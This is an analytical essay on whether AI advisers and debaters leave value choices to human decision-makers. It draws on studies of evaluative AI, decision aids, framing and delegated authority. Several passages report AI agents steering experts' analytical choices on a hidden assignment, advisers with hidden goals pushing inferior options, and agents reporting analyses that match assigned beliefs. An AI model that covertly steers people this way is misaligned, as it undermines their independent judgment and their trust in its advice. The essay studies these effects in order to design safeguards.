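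Suppose a doctor is examining a mole, and 60% of melanomas have irregular pigmentation but only 20% of harmless moles do. All the numbers in this example are invented. If this mole has irregular pigmentation, that evidence has a weight of ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.10, in favor of melanoma. Suppose the mole also lacks a whitish veil, and 70% of melanomas and 95% of harmless moles lack one. That evidence has a weight of ln(0.7/0.95), or about −0.31, so it counts against melanoma. The total is 0.79, which multiplies the odds of melanoma by about 2.2. If the doctor started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the probability rises to about 20%. *Visual Evaluative AI*, a 2024 paper, describes a tool that applies this method to images of skin and shows the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis.

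Whether 20% is enough to justify a biopsy is a value question, like the threshold for restricting a chemical. Weights of evidence don't answer it because they work only for factual questions. "This mole is a melanoma" is true or false, and someone can estimate how often melanomas have a certain color, but there are no such frequencies for "The town should build the wall." The town could use weights of evidence to assess whether the marsh would take fifteen years to work, but not whether it should choose the marsh.

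### An experiment with house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *From Evidence to Decision*, tested the method on 302 people recruited online. Each person judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's answer with an explanation, a second saw only the explanation, and a third saw the weight of evidence for and against each price range. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

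| Result | Recommendation and explanation | Explanation only | Evidence for each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance: followed the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance: differed from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The group with evidence for each option had a significantly better Brier score than either other group and took no longer. The middle column helps explain why. Hiding the AI's answer alone cut over-reliance by about 20 percentage points, but people then ignored much of its good advice too. Showing the evidence for every option reversed most of that loss.

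The improvement in the Brier score was small, though, and all three groups did worse than someone who always said "50%", who would score 0.25. The choice of houses also favored the tool without a recommendation, because following the AI is a bad strategy when it is wrong half the time. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. With a recommendation, people were right about 82% of the time when the AI was right and at most 26% of the time when it was wrong. With evidence for each option, the figures were 76% and at most 47%. If those rates stayed the same and the AI were right a fraction c of the time, the two designs would do equally well when

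0.82c + 0.26(1 − c) = 0.76c + 0.47(1 − c)

The break-even point is where the AI is right roughly three quarters of the time. Above that, people would get more answers right with a recommendation. That point would be lower if some people who rejected a wrong answer chose another wrong one.

In a second experiment, 95 new participants explained their choices in writing. Those given evidence for each option referred to the AI's evidence more often than the other groups did, and many noticed when two price ranges had similar support. But for one expensive house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and the evidence against "high" was strong. The participants all chose "medium". Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. When the evidence supports only one option, leaving out the recommendation makes little difference, because readers can still tell which answer the AI would recommend.

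### A second experiment finds no gain

Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In the study, 375 people in Germany each read 20 facts about four individuals, such as their age and whether they had a degree, and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to £6. One group worked alone and four had different kinds of AI help. The group using evaluative AI could click one button for evidence for a high income and another for evidence against it.

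| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence shown automatically | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI, evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evaluative AI had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy between the groups could all be due to chance. The groups also reported similar mental effort, but people using evaluative AI took significantly longer than those who worked alone or saw only a recommendation.

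The participants' own accounts of their decisions give more reason to doubt the theory. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the individuals, while people with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6, slightly fewer than people who saw only a recommendation. Kornowicz suspects that people with evaluative AI let it do some of their thinking. Or they may have described the AI's evidence as a whole instead of listing individual facts. Either way, there is no sign that withholding the recommendation made people think harder about the case itself.

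About 63% of the evaluative group opened both sets of evidence every time, which Kornowicz considers limited engagement. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, about two thirds of participants opened every document, which the researchers considered a lot. They think it probably helped that people could read the documents next to the claim, without following a link to another website. However, opening the evidence doesn't show that people thought about it, and Kornowicz's participants usually opened the two sides within seconds of each other.

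### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so their result shows only that evidence for each option beat two other kinds of help. Kornowicz's AI was also more reliable, and would have been right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool. A recommendation and two-sided evidence should do about equally well at that accuracy (75%), according to the earlier calculation, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

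The number of options may also matter. With three price ranges, evidence for each one shows people alternatives that a single recommendation leaves out. Laying out both sides adds less when there are only two possible answers, because evidence against a high income is already evidence for a low one. The town has four plans, so its decision is more like the housing task.

Kornowicz's participants made only four estimates each, so their scores varied a lot. Judging by the reported spread, chance could move the gap between two groups by nearly 0.04, enough to hide an improvement as small as the 0.023 that Le and colleagues found over a recommendation. Chance is probably not the full explanation, though, because the evaluative group did 0.029 worse than the group that saw both a recommendation and evidence. Making people click for the evidence may have hurt, since the group that saw the same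 evidence automatically had a better average score. For a council's briefing, it seems safer to put both sides on the page.

### Recommendations and the standard of proof

A recommendation can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. Some people had no AI. Others received a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a way to explore alternatives. The rest explored the evidence without a recommendation. Every group was about equally accurate overall, but people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation.

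Benk and Miller also measured how much evidence people needed before saying yes. Let H be the share of real themes that someone accepts and F the share of false ones, and let Z convert each share to a position on a normal curve. The person's threshold is

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

A higher c means the person demands more evidence. People without AI were strict, with a c of about 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. For people who saw evidence but no recommendation, the drop was 0.09, which could be chance.

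Suppose someone can tell real themes from false ones moderately well (a sensitivity of 1 on the same scale). Lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 raises the share of real themes they accept from about 25% to 37%, and the share of false ones from about 5% to 9%. That may well be an improvement, because the person was missing most of the real themes. But in a criminal investigation, the same shift would nearly double the number of innocent people accused.

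This matters for an advisory debate because the standard of proof is partly a value choice, as with the pesticide that might be harmful. If the council wants strong evidence before it evicts anyone, a recommendation to relocate could lead members to accept weaker evidence without noticing. Knowing more about the task did not protect Benk and Miller's participants from the shift. But they were all laypeople solving word puzzles, and the difference between a drop of 0.09 and one of 0.19 is small. There is stronger evidence that recommendations with explanations lower the threshold.

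### A map of arguments

Evaluative AI began with one model listing evidence. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues have since built a version on language models that lets users explore every possible outcome. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) suggest a map of arguments that several models could build together, with arrows from each argument to those it supports or attacks. Each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, each arrow also has a weight, and a formula calculates each argument's strength after all the support and attacks.

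In their simplified medical example, symptoms such as a high fever support or attack diagnoses such as viral pneumonia, which support or attack treatments. All the arguments start at 0.5. After the calculation, antivirals and antibiotics both score 0.40, and a drug that opens the airways scores 0.31. A doctor who disagrees can change a weight or add an argument, and the scores update. Different models could supply the parts they handle best, or exchange arguments until the points of disagreement are clear.

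This would suit an advisory debate in some ways. A town could see that two objections to the wall both depend on the same rainfall forecast, which is easy to miss in a long transcript. The formulas that Yin and colleagues discuss also guarantee some sensible behavior, such as never lowering an option's rank when a new argument supports it. But they don't know whether small changes in the weights could reverse a ranking. They also assume that someone has already identified the arguments and connections correctly, which they admit is a major bottleneck. They did not test the approach on people.

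A bigger problem for value choices is that a starting weight can represent either how important an argument is or how confident someone is that it is true. Suppose "Relocation would break up the neighborhood" has a weight of 0.5. A council member might lower it to 0.2 because they expect most neighbors to move to the same new street, which is a forecast, or because they don't care much about keeping neighbors together, which is a priority. The map would treat both the same way. An advisory debate would need separate numbers for confidence and importance, and only the principal should set the importance.

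The output is also a ranking, and many readers will treat the top option as the recommendation. Yin and colleagues say the ranking isn't a final decision and reflects the system's own "preferences", given the evidence. That is useful for a diagnosis, but for a flood plan it would be better to show the council the map without the ranking, or to calculate a ranking only after members have entered their own priorities.

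### Patient decision aids

Medicine has much more evidence about a similar division of labor. A patient decision aid explains that there is a choice to make, describes the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out what matters to them, but it leaves the choice to them. For example, a patient with early prostate cancer might use one to compare surgery with regular monitoring and think about how much they would mind the side effects.

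*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants, covering 71 decisions. It was written for Cochrane, an organization that compiles medical evidence, and compares decision aids with usual care, which could be general information, a summary of guidelines or nothing.

| Outcome | Effect of decision aids | Trials |
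|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the options | 11.9 points higher out of 100 | 107 |
| Accurate perception of risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower out of 100 | 58 |
| Conflict from unclear values | 7.9 points lower out of 100 | 55 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 |

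The third result is the closest to the goal of an advisory debate. If 30 in 100 patients would normally make an informed choice that fits their values, an increase of this size would raise the number to about 52. Stacey and colleagues have only moderate confidence in this effect, but high confidence in the others in the table. A choice also counts as a success only if the patient is well informed, so some of the increase may come from better knowledge rather than a better match with patients' values.

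Decision aids made consultations only about 1.5 minutes longer when clinicians used them with patients, and made no clear difference to length when patients used them beforehand. This excludes the time patients spent reading at home. The aids did not change how much patients regretted their choices. Patients may not regret a choice just because they made it with less information, and someone who chose carefully can still have a bad outcome.

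These trials are the best evidence that ordinary people can use a balanced briefing to make difficult personal choices, but they don't isolate the effect of withholding a recommendation. The patients who received an aid also received more information and more help thinking about their values. Most could presumably still ask a doctor for a recommendation. An aid with the same information and a recommendation at the end might have done just as well, or better for patients who wanted one.

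People also wrote and checked the aids in advance. An international collaboration has developed standards for them since 2003. Stacey and Volk (2021) describe these standards in an update, *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*. They cover balance, how to present probabilities, the use of personal stories and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, among other things. Specialists can justify spending months on a decision aid for prostate cancer because thousands of patients will face the same choice. An AI would write the town's briefing once, for one council, perhaps in an afternoon. Debaters could do some of the checking by attacking each other's claims, but neither the experiments on evaluative AI nor the trials in the review tested whether that is good enough.

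The advisory debate could still include the step that decision aids use to help people clarify their values. In the flood-plan example, the council names its goals at the start and weighs them at the end, with little help in between. A decision aid would first ask members to consider a few concrete tradeoffs, such as how much they would pay to keep the school open. An AI could ask these questions as long as it didn't suggest the answers.

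A trial could test the missing comparison. Volunteers would weight safety, savings and continuity, and all would read the same briefing by opposing AI debaters on the four flood plans. Half would also see a recommendation. Researchers could score the plans using each person's own weights and measure how far that person's choice fell short of the best one. Someone with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 who chose Wetland would lose 0.6 points, because Wetland scores 6.2 and Wall scores 6.8. It is hard to decide when to ask for the weights. If people state them before reading, the briefing may give them a good reason to change them, and a choice based on the new weights would look like a mistake. If they state them afterwards, they may adjust the weights to justify what they chose.

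## How much of the choice survives the way the AI presents it?

An adviser who makes no recommendation can still influence the choice. Somebody has to decide what to measure, which options to mention and which argument to make first, and each of these decisions can favor one side even when every fact is correct. In *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), Anthropic researchers ran a randomized trial to test the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert working with it makes the decisions that matter.

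### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports on 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates a program's effects. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized a voluntary advisory service for farms. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and had set a threshold of a roughly 3% to 4% productivity gain.

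The analysts faced four analytical decisions on the way to a recommendation. Both options were defensible each time. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the full list:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time |
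| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent favored. In a prompt, the researchers told the agent to argue honestly for that option, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants did not know about the coin flip or the prompt. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute any consistent difference between participants whose agents favored opposite options to the agents' leanings.

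Some of these decisions look technical but are close to value choices. Weighting every farm equally makes a smallholder's gain count as much as a large landowner's. Suppose 90 small farms grow half the crop and 10 large farms grow the other half. If the service raises productivity by 5% on the small farms and not at all on the large ones, the average gain is 4.5% when farms are weighted equally and 2.5% when they are weighted by production. Only the first figure meets the board's threshold, so an agent that prefers one weighting can determine the recommendation by using it, without mentioning the choice.

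### How to read the 86%

On the four analytical decisions, participants went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Herdağdelen and colleagues also give a flip rate of 72 percentage points, meaning that people chose an option 72 points more often when the agent leaned toward it than when it leaned away. Both figures describe the same result. Let a be the share who choose option A when the agent leans toward A, and b the share who choose A when the agent leans toward B. The flip rate is a − b. If both leans are equally common, the share who follow the agent is

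½[a + (1 − b)] = ½[1 + (a − b)]

and a flip rate of 0.72 makes this 0.86.

A simple model shows what the 72 points could mean. Suppose a share d of choices always defers to the agent and the rest ignore it. The choices that ignore the agent will still match its lean half the time by luck, so the follow rate is

d + (1 − d)/2

With d = 0.72, this is 0.72 + 0.14 = 0.86. In the model, the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts determined the other 28%, half of which happened to agree with the agent.

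The model can mislead, mainly because it counts people as deferring whether they accept whatever the agent proposes or read its reasons, find them good and agree, which is what advice is for. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know how many participants were of each kind. The model also leaves out anyone who reacts against advice. If 4% of choices always went against the lean, 76% would have to defer to produce the same flip rate. We also can't tell from the figure whether about a quarter of analysts were independent throughout or all of them were independent about a quarter of the time. A manager could find consistently independent analysts only in the first case.

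Still, persuasion is less reassuring here than it sounds, because each side had good reasons and a participant would probably have been persuaded of the opposite if the coin had landed the other way. People who had weighed both cases should have been harder to sway. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, on 77% of decisions the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. On 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently, and Herdağdelen and colleagues trace its influence to "making the case for only one option".

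The agent also swayed people who had already taken a side. When it disagreed with them, 60% switched, compared with about 7% when it agreed (a difference of 53 points, p < .001).

### From small choices to the large one

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller direct effect. It raised the chance that a participant recommended the favored policy by 17 points (p = 0.069), and a rough calculation puts the 95% confidence interval between about zero and 35 points. The researchers also checked whether the lean made people recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The difference was 23 points, but this could also be due to chance (p = 0.110).

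The leans on the four analytical decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. By the time participants reached the last decision, most had an estimate that already pointed to an answer. Analysts may therefore be less independent on policy than the earlier numbers alone suggest. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, and with 50 people the 82% could easily be several points off. Still, the example of the small farms shows that the earlier decisions could plausibly shape the recommendation in this way.

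In an advisory debate about rolling out the service, four decisions that nobody debated might already have settled the matter if both debaters worked from an estimate that one agent had produced. This could happen even if the debaters had equal space and every claim was checked. The debate therefore has to start earlier, with the choices that produce the table of consequences.

### What the analysts remembered

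Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody guessed that the researchers had assigned the agent a side. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

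Some of this is innocent, since a person explaining a choice usually gives the reason and leaves out where they heard it. But a council's minutes would leave out the source too, and members asked how much they relied on the AI would probably underestimate it. People had this blind spot long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses and asked people to value them. Real estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years of experience, were swayed as much as students were. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while most of the agents denied it.

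Years of work, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference in the trial either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news summary. This seems to conflict with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to check the agent's work. The two results are compatible if expertise mainly helps people find mistakes. In the cooperative's analysis, neither option was a mistake, so experts had no error to find.

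### How far the trial generalizes

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan, which limits researchers' freedom to choose whichever test gives the best result, but they did so after the first 17 participants had started. The late registration matters little for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the borderline effects.

The trial used one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years or less of analysis experience. People may defend their views more firmly in a field they have worked in for decades, and a town councillor may care more about the town than an analyst cares about a fictional cooperative. The agent also had instructions to favor a side, which most agents don't. But an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so it also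 favored certain options. If thousands of teams used it, they could reach the same conclusions and take their agreement as confirmation.

Giving up the agent would also have drawbacks. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with AI. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. An organization that banned the agent to avoid its leanings might get more independent judgments based on worse analysis.

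Two other recent experiments suggest how much the setting matters. In one, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, such as a fitness tracker that required a subscription. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that, across 233 participants, these advisers shifted preferences toward the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of participants called each of these advisers helpful. The shift was smaller than in the cooperative trial, even though the advisers were trying to mislead people. One likely reason is that the better option was available and some people found it.

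In the second experiment, from *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. In the final sample of 572 people, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the average donation. People may be harder to sway on a decision about their own money than on a choice between statistical methods, which would be good news for value choices. But comparing averages can miss advice that makes some people more generous and others less so. The coin-flip design avoids this because researchers know which way each adviser was pushing.

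### Does an opponent cancel the framing?

The agent in the trial argued unopposed for one option, so the obvious remedy is to add an opponent. Political scientists have studied this remedy for decades because voters usually hear both sides frame an issue.

In an experiment, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people whether they would allow an extremist group to hold a rally. 85% were in favor when the question stressed free speech, and 45% when it stressed the risk of violence, which is a flip rate of 40 points in the terms of the later trial. When people heard both considerations together, their answers depended more on their own political values. An advisory debate aims for that result. It is also more informative than a move toward the middle, because an average can land there when everyone is confused. Hartman and Weber (2009) list several other studies in which competing frames weakened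 each other.

Chong and Druckman (2007) tested when competing frames offset each other. According to the notes on adambrown.info, they thought earlier research had exaggerated the power of framing by showing people one frame or none. They therefore prepared one strong and one weak frame for each side of an issue and tested different combinations. On managing urban growth, for example, the strong frame in favor was about preserving open space, and the strong frame against was about economic costs. Competition changed the effect of framing without eliminating it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it. Two strong frames could offset each other, but a weak frame did little against a strong one.

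Suppose 65% of people would support a policy after a neutral question. A strong favorable frame adds 20 points and an equally strong opposing frame subtracts 20, so support stays at 65%. If the opposing frame subtracts only 5 points, support ends at 80%, even though a reader of the transcript would still find both sides represented. Real opinions don't add up so neatly, but the problem remains. A "strong" frame here is one that people find persuasive, and it can persuade them because it is vivid or frightening. In a debate over a flood wall, the debater against it has to talk about bond payments over thirty years, while the debater for it can describe water coming through a child's bedroom window, so the contest would be uneven even if both were equally skilled.

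Most of the evidence on AI advice from two sides, such as the experiments on unfamiliar science and house prices, concerns questions with right answers. The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the cooperative trial with two agents leaning opposite ways, which nobody seems to have done.

AI debaters that run their own analyses may disagree about the results as well as how to interpret them. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents opposing prior beliefs and the same data in political science, public health, psychology and biology. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, partly because they tried many analyses and then reported ones that matched their assigned beliefs. Opposed debaters could do the same and give the council two estimates, each from a respectable method. Presenting both is more honest than presenting one, but the council can't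 weigh them sensibly unless someone explains which analytical choice makes them differ.

An opponent can also shape how the reader combines the two cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people receive numerical advice from a company's AI and from a personal one. In some rounds, researchers set the company's number so that the average of the two equals the correct answer. If the target is t and the personal AI recommends p, the company's AI recommends

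2t − p

If the target is 50 and the personal recommendation is 40, the AI recommends 60, so people who split the difference land on 50. This helps them in the experiment because the target is the truth. A debater with a different target could steer people toward it in the same way, as long as it saw its opponent's number first. This is another reason, besides the second speaker's advantage with AI judges, to have debaters commit to their estimates at the same time.

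### Options that neither side raises

Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained in his memoirs about memos that listed several options but left the president only one he could accept. He joked that the classic case would be a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender. The writer of such a memo makes the decision for the president, even though the memo looks balanced.

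Someone who wanted the flood wall could list it between doing nothing and moving the entire town. Removing dominated options would not help, because doing nothing is the cheapest plan and moving everyone is the safest, so no other plan beats either of them on every goal. Any option that beats all the others on one goal passes the dominance test, however absurd it is otherwise. The test does remove a subtler kind of padding, which is a slightly worse version of another option on the list. Huber, Payne and Puto found in 1982 that people choose an option more often when the list also contains such a version of it.

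Leaving out a good option can steer the choice at least as effectively as adding bad ones. A council member who puts a weight of 0.4 on safety and 0.3 on each of the other goals would choose Wetland, which totals 6.8. Without Wetland on the list, the same member would choose Wall, which totals 6.2. The debaters for Wall and Relocation could both benefit from never mentioning Wetland, even if they disagreed about everything else. So the right to add options has to belong to someone who isn't defending one, and the council should be able to add options at any point before the vote.

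### Assumptions that both sides share

Debaters only correct each other where they differ. If a model chooses the same measure in nearly every run, two copies of it will usually argue about the recommendation using that measure, and neither will have a reason to question it unless it favors one side.

Models also bring expectations about the subject. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), agents analyzed medical evidence that an exposure was harmful. They always concluded that it was harmful when it was labeled "alcohol", but only about 12% of the time when a different label made the same evidence go against their expectations. Much of the difference came from whether they adjusted for things that happen after the exposure, such as medication use. This adjustment can hide part of the harm. Two debaters with the same expectation could both make it and agree on a misleading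 estimate, which the fourth step of the flood-plan debate would then record as a settled fact.

The gap shrank to 72 points when the researchers' prompt named the effect the agents should estimate, and to 54 when it also identified which measurements came after the exposure. Specifying the question more precisely therefore helps, but it leaves a large gap and depends on the user already knowing what to specify. A council could leave less for the debaters to decide by telling them to count every household equally, but few councils would think to mention the timing of a measurement.

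### The order of the arguments and of the votes

Order affects human readers too, and its effect depends on timing. Chong and Druckman (2010) found that when competing messages arrive days or weeks apart, most people give more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one fades. People who form a considered opinion as they go tend instead to stick with what they heard first. A council that hears about the wall in March and the marsh in May may lean toward the marsh only because it came second.

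The order of voting can matter even when everyone has read a perfect briefing. Suppose three council members rank the plans like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wall | Relocation | Wetland |
| B | Relocation | Wetland | Wall |
| C | Wetland | Wall | Relocation |

Different weights on the scores in the flood-plan table can produce all three rankings. By two votes to one, the members prefer Wall to Relocation, Relocation to Wetland, and Wetland to Wall. This cycle is an example of Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. If the members vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the plan that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore picks the plan, and better arguments about floods don't change that. Given the members' priorities, an adviser could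 instantly work out which order would make a particular plan win, so the council should settle its voting procedure before the debate begins.

### A custodian who has no side

The political scientist Alexander George tried to solve a similar problem for American presidents. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he proposed that advisers with different views hold a structured debate in front of the president. He thought competition alone would not be enough, because one department might have more staff, better information or a more persuasive secretary, and the best-equipped side would win whatever the merits. He also wanted enough time for real argument and a president willing to take part.

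George gave the job of keeping the debate fair to a custodian, who would strengthen the weaker side, find someone to argue for an unpopular option and arrange independent checks. He warned that the custodian shouldn't also be an adviser with a favorite policy, since the two roles conflict. His list of ways advice goes wrong shows what opposition can miss. For example, advisers may argue hard without covering the full range of options, or agree too quickly on what the problem is. Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the people who tested the plan's key assumptions were the ones promoting it.

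AI debate makes parts of George's scheme easier. Two copies of a model have equal skill and access to documents, and a developer can assign one to defend an option that no official would risk defending. The custodian is harder to replace. A third copy of the same model would probably share the debaters' biases and fail to challenge their assumptions. A town clerk could do the job with help from a different model, but would have considerable power over the outcome. George's proposal has the same weakness, because a custodian who decides which side is weak or which option is missing is not entirely neutral. The council could at least require a public log of every option and argument the custodian added or refused.

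### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Herdağdelen and colleagues recommend making decision points visible during the work and having people say their own assumptions aloud. They suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view before offering one. They also warn organizations that a signature on a report is becoming weaker evidence that somebody exercised independent judgment. The evidence for these safeguards varies.

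The evidence that recording the principal's view first protects it is fairly weak. In the trial, 60% of people who had taken a side still switched when the agent disagreed. In the donation experiment, the advice had no effect, but everyone who received it had stated a preference beforehand, so there is no way to tell whether that was the reason. The record is still useful because a council can use it to see how far its view has moved and ask what moved it. KIberblick advises users to write down their inclination before typing a prompt. A council would do better to record its priorities than a favorite plan, which members might then feel obliged to defend. The debaters shouldn't see the record, because models readily took the side that a judge seemed to favor.

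The case for presenting the strongest argument for each side is much better. It draws on the human debate experiments, the house-price study and the research on political frames, though only the research on political frames deals with questions that have no right answer. People need these arguments for the intermediate decisions as well as the final one. In the cooperative's case, that means seeing a short argument for each way of weighting farms before anyone calculates an average.

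Swapping the order works only for a group, because a single reader can't read both orders fresh. If half the council reads the case for the wall first and the other half reads the case for the marsh first, the effect of order should roughly cancel in the vote. With nine members, the cancellation will be imperfect, but a large difference between the two halves would be a useful warning that the order may be affecting votes.

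Independently built models are promising because of a simple calculation. Let m be the probability that one debater misses an important consideration and r the correlation between the two debaters' misses. The probability that both miss it is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

If two debaters each miss 30% of the considerations, and what one misses is independent of what the other misses, 9% are missed by both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.8, as might well be true of two copies of one model, both miss about 26%, which is barely better than a single debater. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) prompted two different coding agents to be biased and compared how this changed 193 modeling decisions. The changes were essentially uncorrelated (r = −0.03), which gives some reason to hope that different models are closer to independent. But this measures how agents respond to an instruction to be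 biased, and the expectations they pick up from similar training data could be much more alike.

The principal has the most direct control when the briefing shows what would change the choice. If it gives the weights at which the best flood plan changes, no debater has to say what safety is worth. The same method can expose the intermediate decisions. The cooperative's analysis involves four choices with two options each, so an agent could run all 2⁴ = 16 versions in minutes. If 15 versions support a rollout, the agent's leanings hardly matter. If the result depends on how the analyst weights farms, the board can discuss whether the cooperative serves farms or harvests. Turner similarly wants his own AI assistant to state such choices and explain why he might choose differently.

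This safeguard has the strongest reasoning behind it but the least direct evidence, since none of these experiments tested whether people who see such a breakdown resist an adviser's lean. It also covers only the choices that someone has listed. A developer could measure the remaining influence by repeating the coin flip on the briefing itself. Researchers would have two editors, one who favors Wall and one who favors Wetland, each write a version with the same facts, then give the two versions to different volunteers. With 100 readers per version, the margin of error on the flip rate would be about 14 points, small enough to tell whether two-sided presentation had lowered the rate from 72 to 20. They would need at least 200 readers per version to tell 20 from 10.

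## Will people go on making the value choices, and should they?

A town council might study its first AI briefing closely but, a few years later, approve whatever the AI suggests because fifty briefings arrive every month. The council would still have the legal right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In a company, for example, shareholders have formal authority over the board, but top executives may dominate the board and in turn approve most of what their divisions propose.

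### How an adviser gains real authority

In the model, a principal and an adviser can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates. The principal learns what all of them would bring with probability E and otherwise learns nothing, and the adviser does the same with probability e. An informed principal picks their own favorite, whatever the adviser says. An uninformed principal approves the adviser's proposal, because picking a project blindly could turn out much worse. So the adviser in effect decides with probability

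(1 − E)e

Suppose an AI adviser is informed 95% of the time. If the council is informed 60% of the time, the AI decides 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of cases. If the council's rate falls to 5%, the AI decides about 90%. The council can still overrule the AI, and the minutes still record a vote each time.

The principal chooses how hard to investigate. Let B be what the principal gains from their favorite project, and let α be the congruence between the two parties, which in the simplest version is the probability that both prefer the same project. If they prefer different ones, the adviser's favorite is worth nothing to the principal. The principal's expected payoff is

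EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is the cost of becoming informed. It pays to keep investigating until

(1 − αe)B = g′(E)

The left side is the benefit of a little more checking, and the right side is the effort it takes. So people check more when the stakes are high, and less when the adviser knows a lot or shares their aims.

The number of decisions matters because they all draw on the same attention. If the burden on the principal rises with the square of the total attention, the principal gives the same total however many decisions there are, split equally among them. With twelve times as many decisions, each one's share, E, would fall from 0.6 to 0.05. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) raises the same problem for people who supervise AI agents, asking how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. It notes that such limits depend on the goal and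 the field.

Urgency also lowers E. When a project loses value with every week of delay, a principal who trusts the adviser enough will approve it without examining it. Committees can make things worse, because each member may leave the reading to the others. Suppose a single decision maker would be informed 60% of the time. If nine people who find the reading just as hard split the benefit equally, the chance that at least one of them is informed falls to about 34%.

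With more trust in the AI, the council can control much less and still get what it wants more often. Suppose α rises from 0.5 to 0.9 because the AI has become better at serving the council. With the same costs as before, E falls from 0.6 to about 0.17, and the AI's share of decisions rises from 38% to 79%. But the share of decisions that end with the council's favorite plan also rises, from 79% to 88%, so the council would have little reason to complain.

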